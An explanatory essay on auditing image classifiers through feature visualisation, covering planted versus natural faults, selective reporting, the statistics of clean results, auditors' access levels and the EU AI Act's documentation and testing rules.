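The study covered three types of method: attribution, measuring a network's sensitivity to a concept chosen by the user, and ranking training images by their influence on an answer. It did not include feature visualisation, so it doesn't show that feature visualisation also fails when users don't know what to look for. Auditors are usually in that position, but few tests of feature visualisation reproduce it. In the benchmark of 12 faults, for example, people chose from eight options that included the right answer.

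Recent studies have the same gap. In the tests on freight cars with graffiti and chest X-rays with drains, the researchers already knew about the faults.

### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Casper and colleagues warn that a planted fault may be much easier to find than a natural one because the network learns an unusually strong association. Their results suggest that whether people can recognise and name the trigger matters more than the strength of the association. Style triggers changed the label in 94 per cent of images on average and object triggers in only 37 per cent, yet people using the best methods identified the object triggers far more often. This is encouraging for the wok audit, since noodles are a familiar object and changed the label at a similar rate (45 per cent) in the 2019 tests.

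But noodles are normal in an image of a wok, so a viewer may not think them worth mentioning. The planted objects did not fit their labels, so they stood out, as a fork does in an image that is supposed to show a cicada.

The benchmark also identifies the faulty label in advance, while the auditor of an ordinary classifier has to decide which of 1,000 labels to examine. Every label in the test has a fault, so the results don't measure how often people would report a fault that isn't there. Suppose 10 out of 100 labels have a serious fault, and an auditor finds half of them but also reports faults in 10 per cent of the other 90. The auditor will have reported 5 real faults and 9 false ones, so nearly two thirds of the findings will be wrong, and someone will have to test them all to tell which are real.

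*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes a programme that developed software to detect networks with planted faults. False alarms were a persistent problem. Networks that nobody had tampered with sometimes learned spurious correlations, which the software flagged as planted faults. These detections are errors in a test for tampering, but they may reveal the faults that an auditor looking for spurious features wants to find. A detector's false-alarm rate in a security test therefore doesn't carry over directly to an audit.

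The same report gives an example of a natural fault that would be hard to see in any visualisation. In an exploratory analysis, a network performed significantly differently on military facilities in pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. The researchers found this by comparing error rates across recorded attributes such as time and cloud cover. If a collection has such records, this comparison can find faults with no recognisable shape.

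### Selective reporting

Most published examples of faults in ordinary networks are selected successes. Casper and colleagues looked for earlier cases in which researchers had used an interpretation of an ImageNet classifier to design a patch that changed the label, and found nine. Three came from the activation atlases and three each from two later projects, and all were designed by hand through trial and error. One of the projects also tried and failed to make the network mistake traffic lights for flies. Failures like this are rarely published, so the nine successes could have come from 12 attempts or several hundred.

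Demonstrations of audit tools can be even less informative. *VISCUIT* (Lee, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that helps people work out why a classifier does badly on certain groups of photographs. The developers demonstrate it on a network that predicts whether a person is smiling, having increased the proportion of smiling people with black hair in the training data. An imaginary user, Jane, suspects that the network relies on black hair and uses the program to confirm this. The example shows how the tool works, but it is no evidence of how often real users would succeed, because the developers knew the answer and invented the user.

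A better approach is to search automatically, by a fixed rule, and report every result. Casper and colleagues did this with their search for natural patches, which works as follows:

1. Use an image generator to make ten patches that push the classifier towards the chosen label.
2. Compare the activations for these patches with those for 265,457 small natural pictures, and keep the 300 most similar. Leave out any picture for which the chosen label is already among the classifier's top ten answers.
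3. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs and keep the ten that raise the label's probability most.

The search found working patches for all nine earlier cases, and in most cases the patches had features similar to those people had found. It also found new cases. For example, pasting a cat into photographs of photocopiers made a ResNet-18 label them as printers.

The researchers then ran the search for every ImageNet class, pairing each with the five labels that the network most often confused with it. This gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 patches. About 7 per cent of the patches changed the label to the intended one in at least half of the photographs, while pieces cut from photographs of the intended class did so 10 per cent of the time. Counting only the best patch for each pair raised the patches' rate to about 19 per cent. The researchers seem to have chosen and scored the patches on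 the same photographs, which would make these rates somewhat too high.

Patches rarely worked between unrelated classes. Across 100 pairs of a clothing item and something seen in traffic, such as a cardigan and a fire engine, only 1 of 1,000 patches changed the label in at least half of the photographs. Yet for 87 of the 100 pairs, at least one patch changed the label in at least one photograph, so someone looking for a striking example could have found one for most of the pairs.

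## What an audit report can claim, and who can trust it

Readers of an audit report can't tell whether a successful result is typical or hand-picked unless the auditor reports the attempts that failed. Readers also need enough detail about each test to judge how far its result applies.

### What to put in the report

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The feature, the label, whether the auditor added or removed the feature, and the kind of photograph |
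| Model | The exact version, with a fingerprint of the file that holds the weights |
| Access and independence | What the auditor could inspect, who paid, and whether the company could change the report |
| Units | Which units the auditor visualised, how they ranked them, and how many they passed over |
| Visualisations | The settings, the similarity scores, and either every image or the rule for choosing which to show |
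| Readers | What each reader wrote, including rival interpretations, and their answers for the control units |
| Tests | Where the photographs came from, the patches and controls, and the prediction made in advance |
| Results | The counts for the feature and for the controls, the difference between them, and its interval |
| Failed hypotheses | Every feature that had no clear effect, and every label for which nobody found a suspicious feature |

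The fingerprint is a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if anyone alters a weight. It matters because a result for one version may not hold for the next. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. If a company retrains its classifier, somebody has to repeat the noodle test, preferably on new photographs, because the developer may have used the old ones to correct the model. Cen and Alur also warn that reusing data across audits invalidates the usual statistical guarantees.

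The entry on access and independence follows a recommendation in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which argues that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditor's access and methods. The paper also describes how companies that choose and pay their own auditors may prefer those who give favourable results, and how auditors may become less strict to compete. A regulator or journalist whom the company has not hired is under less of this pressure.

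The closest official model for such a report is *Annex IV* of the EU's AI Act, which lists what the provider of a "high-risk" system must document. The list includes the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the measures used and why they are appropriate, and the test logs. The responsible people must date and sign all test reports. A provider who followed the list would therefore have to include tests that found nothing, but would not have to mention the units that an auditor did not test.

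### Which claims the evidence allows

The auditor can word a conclusion in several ways, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A visualisation of "wok" suggests noodles | Blinded readers name noodles more often than they do for the controls | Whether noodles have any effect in photographs |
| This unit responds to noodles | Its activations on new photographs with and without noodles, including empty woks and other foods | Whether the unit affects the label |
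| Adding noodles changed the label to "wok" in this share of these images | A paste test with controls on new photographs | Whether other pictures of noodles, or noodles in the pan, have the same effect |
| Removing noodles changed the label from "wok" in this share of these images | A removal test with controls on photographs of woks | Whether noodles can produce the label without a wok |
| In use, the classifier labels this share of frying pans with noodles "wok" | A random sample of such pictures from actual users | Whether the noodles are the cause |

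Exploratory use alone can support only the claim about the visualisation. The other claims need confirmation on photographs. An auditor can establish an effect on the label without knowing which unit produces it, so a report may support the claim about the label but not the one about the unit.

With the invented figures from the paired test of noodle and rice patches, a sound conclusion might read:

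> Four of five readers who did not know the hypothesis saw noodles in the visualisation of the "wok" logit. Pasting one picture of noodles into the corner of 200 new photographs of frying pans changed version 3.2's label to "wok" in 110 of them (55 per cent). A rice patch of the same size in the same place did so in 30 (15 per cent). The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 32 to 48, for these two patches on photographs of this kind. The audit did not test other pictures of noodles, the removal of noodles from photographs of woks, or how often users submit frying pans with noodles in them. Tests of three other features found no clear effect.

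An overstated conclusion from the same audit might read:

> Feature visualisation shows that the classifier recognises woks by their noodles. Noodles cause 55 per cent of its errors on frying pans. The audit found no other biases, so the classifier will be reliable once the developer corrects this one.

The overstated version attributes the paste test's finding to the visualisation. It also describes how the classifier recognises woks, although the auditor tested only frying pans and never removed noodles from a photograph. The 55 per cent is the share of altered photographs that changed label, not the share of the classifier's ordinary errors that noodles cause. The overstated version also leaves out the 15 per cent that changed label with rice. The auditor tested only four features, too few to justify calling the classifier reliable.

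The published result from 2019 supports less than the sound conclusion does, because OpenAI gave no rate for the control patch.

### Why a clean result is weak

Suppose that the auditor pastes noodles into 300 independently sampled photographs of frying pans and no label changes. The true rate could still be above zero. If noodles changed the label in 1 per cent of such photographs, the chance of seeing no change in 300 would be

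0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 per cent. A true rate above 1 per cent would make a clean result even less likely, so the auditor can say with about 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. The general shortcut is the rule of three. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, the upper limit of a 95 per cent interval for its rate is about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) To bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent, the auditor would need about 3,000 photographs.

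A rate just under 1 per cent may still matter. If users submit 100,000 such pictures a year, it would mean almost 1,000 wrong labels. A clean result in 300 photographs can't rule out a rate of 0.5 per cent, because that rate would produce a clean result about 22 per cent of the time.

The photographs also have to be independent. Pasting ten noodle patches into each of 30 photographs gives 300 images, but if all ten versions of a photograph tend to get the same label, the auditor learns little more than they would from 30 images, and the limit is closer to 10 per cent. The limit also applies only to the kind of photograph sampled, so a test on pans against a white background provides no limit for pans on a cluttered stove.

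The rule of three provides no information about features that nobody tested. For example, the same classifier might label any pan "wok" if it has a yellow price sticker. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue more generally that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions.

Looking at visualisations for other features helps only as far as the method finds faults. In the main benchmark, people identified just under half of the planted faults, even with images from nine methods. Suppose that half of all classifiers of some type have a serious fault, and that an audit finds the fault in half of those and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 classifiers, 25 would fail the audit and 75 would pass, including 25 with a fault. A clean result would therefore lower the probability of a fault from 50 to 33 per cent.

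### Who has to prove what

How strong a clean result is also depends on what the auditor assumes at the start. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a hypothesis test, in which one assumption stands until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. They compare this assumption to a legal presumption. In the wok audit, let r be the share of frying-pan photographs whose label changes to "wok" when the auditor adds noodles, and suppose that the standard allows at most 1 per cent. The classifier complies if

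r − 0.01 ≤ 0

If the auditor assumes that the classifier complies, finding no changed labels in 300 photographs gives no reason to reject that assumption, but neither would finding none in ten photographs, or testing no photographs at all. Cen and Alur stress that such a test can reject its starting assumption but can't confirm it. If the auditor instead assumes that the classifier does not comply, 300 photographs with no changed labels are enough to reject that assumption at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Ten are not enough, because a classifier with a 1 per cent rate of changed labels would pass a test of ten photographs about 90 per cent of the time.

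Who has the burden of proof affects how much data the company has an incentive to disclose. The company gains by providing as little as possible when the auditor has to prove a fault, but by providing more when it has to prove that its classifier complies.

Cen and Alur use the example of Local Law 144, a New York City law on automated hiring tools. City rules require enough data for a "statistically significant" bias audit but don't specify the starting assumption. If the auditor starts by assuming that a tool is fair, and it is, more data won't produce the significant result that the rules seem to require.

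### How much access an auditor needs

An outside auditor may not be able to see inside the network. Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, the auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, the documentation and the company's own test results.

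The steps of the wok audit need different levels of access. A paste test requires only queries. Activation maximisation uses gradients, and ranking units requires their activations and weights, so both normally need white-box access. An auditor who sees only the classifier's scores could estimate the gradient of a label's score, but this takes a very large number of queries and doesn't give gradients for individual units. Checking whether noodles are common in the training photographs of woks requires the training data.

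Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their results depend on those guesses. Black-box tests have been unreliable at finding faults that ordinary test sets miss, including planted ones. They also reveal little about how to correct a fault, beyond training the model on the examples it got wrong, which may not remove the cause. The paper cites the activation atlases and the benchmark of planted faults as evidence that internal access helps. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are imperfect and that even full access doesn't guarantee a good audit.

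Cen and Alur ask what minimum access an auditor needs. Training data, training code or a description of the network's structure can't establish how the finished model behaves, because each is compatible with many different models. Queries to the finished model can, so Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least query access. It exposes fewer trade secrets and less private data than broader access, and makes it harder for outsiders to find weaknesses to exploit. It also lets an auditor use the same test on networks with different structures. A noodle test designed for InceptionV1 would work unchanged on a vision transformer, whereas feature visualisation would require the auditor to choose new units and perhaps a new visualisation method.

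Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, and that internal access can reveal more about how to correct a fault. The two groups differ mainly over how much access to require routinely. Cen and Alur think full access to everything that went into a model is often unnecessary, partly because auditors can't design a new procedure for every system. Casper and colleagues think that anyone who wants a more thorough audit should provide more access, and that the risk of leaks is manageable.

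In a visualisation audit, Casper and colleagues have the stronger case on finding hypotheses, because an auditor restricted to queries can test whether noodles change the label but has to think of noodles first. Query access, which is Cen and Alur's minimum, is enough to establish that noodles change the label.

Casper and colleagues also describe ways to give auditors internal access without handing over the model. Auditors can send programs to run on the company's servers, or work in a secure room at its offices. They compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. Contracts and professional rules can add penalties for leaks, as in financial auditing.

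Feature visualisation would suit the remote arrangement, since the auditor needs the finished images and not the weights. Ranking the units is riskier for the company. Casper and colleagues warn that the products of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct a model's parameters, and an auditor ranks units in the last layer by exactly these products. The company could reasonably share the order of the units without the numbers, but then the auditor would know which units to visualise without knowing how much each one matters.

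### Why outsiders should bring their own images

An owner who can alter a model can make its feature visualisations misrepresent how it behaves. An outside auditor who doesn't fully trust the owner should therefore base conclusions on tests with their own images, even if the visualisations show nothing suspicious.

Casper and colleagues note that developers who know what a black-box test contains can change the model's answers on the test cases without correcting the underlying fault. The auditor should therefore choose the photographs independently and keep them private until the test is over. The auditor should also confirm that the company uses the version that was tested. If the weights file in use is accessible, the auditor can compare its fingerprint with that of the tested file. An auditor who can only query the model can submit the same photographs to the public service and compare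 the answers, though matching answers on a few hundred photographs don't prove that the two models are identical.

### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets out duties for high-risk systems, but most of these duties do not apply yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation that postponed them. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for certain listed uses, including some in law enforcement and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. For most systems already on the market by then, the duties will apply only if their design changes significantly. An online shop's classifier of pans would hardly count as high-risk, but one that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays probably would.

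According to the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, organisations that use a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must state its expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it, which could include an audit finding. For example, if a classifier for collapsed lungs relies on chest drains, it may be less accurate for untreated patients, and a hospital would need to know that. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable".

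For some systems, a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess products) checks the provider's documents. The European Commission's text of *Annex VII* allows the body to demand further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can see the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary, it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking, and it gives reasons for its request.

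National authorities that supervise products already on the market face a similar limit. Under *Article 74*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they get the documentation and data, but they get the source code only if they need it to assess the system and other checks have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

This order is awkward for feature visualisation, which is most useful at the start of an audit, when nobody knows what to test. Unless the provider offers access earlier, a notified body could make visualisations only after its other methods had failed. The rules are broader for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, where the European Commission's AI Office may order the operator to give access to the system and explain it.

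None of these provisions mentions feature visualisation or requires a specific explanation technique. A provider could use visualisations to decide what to test, but the documents it must submit mainly describe the system, its data and its test results.

Notified bodies for medical devices also emphasise data. Team-NB, their European association, expects its members to need access to manufacturers' data and, if necessary, to independent, well-documented data for additional tests (*European Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). This fits the case for testing with the auditor's own images, although suitable medical images are much harder to obtain than photographs of pans. Team-NB thought a planned European system for sharing health data could help, but did not expect it to be fully in place when the high-risk duties began. The EU has since postponed those duties.

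The summary of *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), a paper by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), calls the secure and reliable use of explanation methods in official assessment procedures questionable. It describes the methods as useful for discovery in research and for improving models in industry. The BSI wrote the paper partly for the experts working out how to put the AI Act into practice. The warning covers methods that explain a model after training and does not single out feature visualisation.
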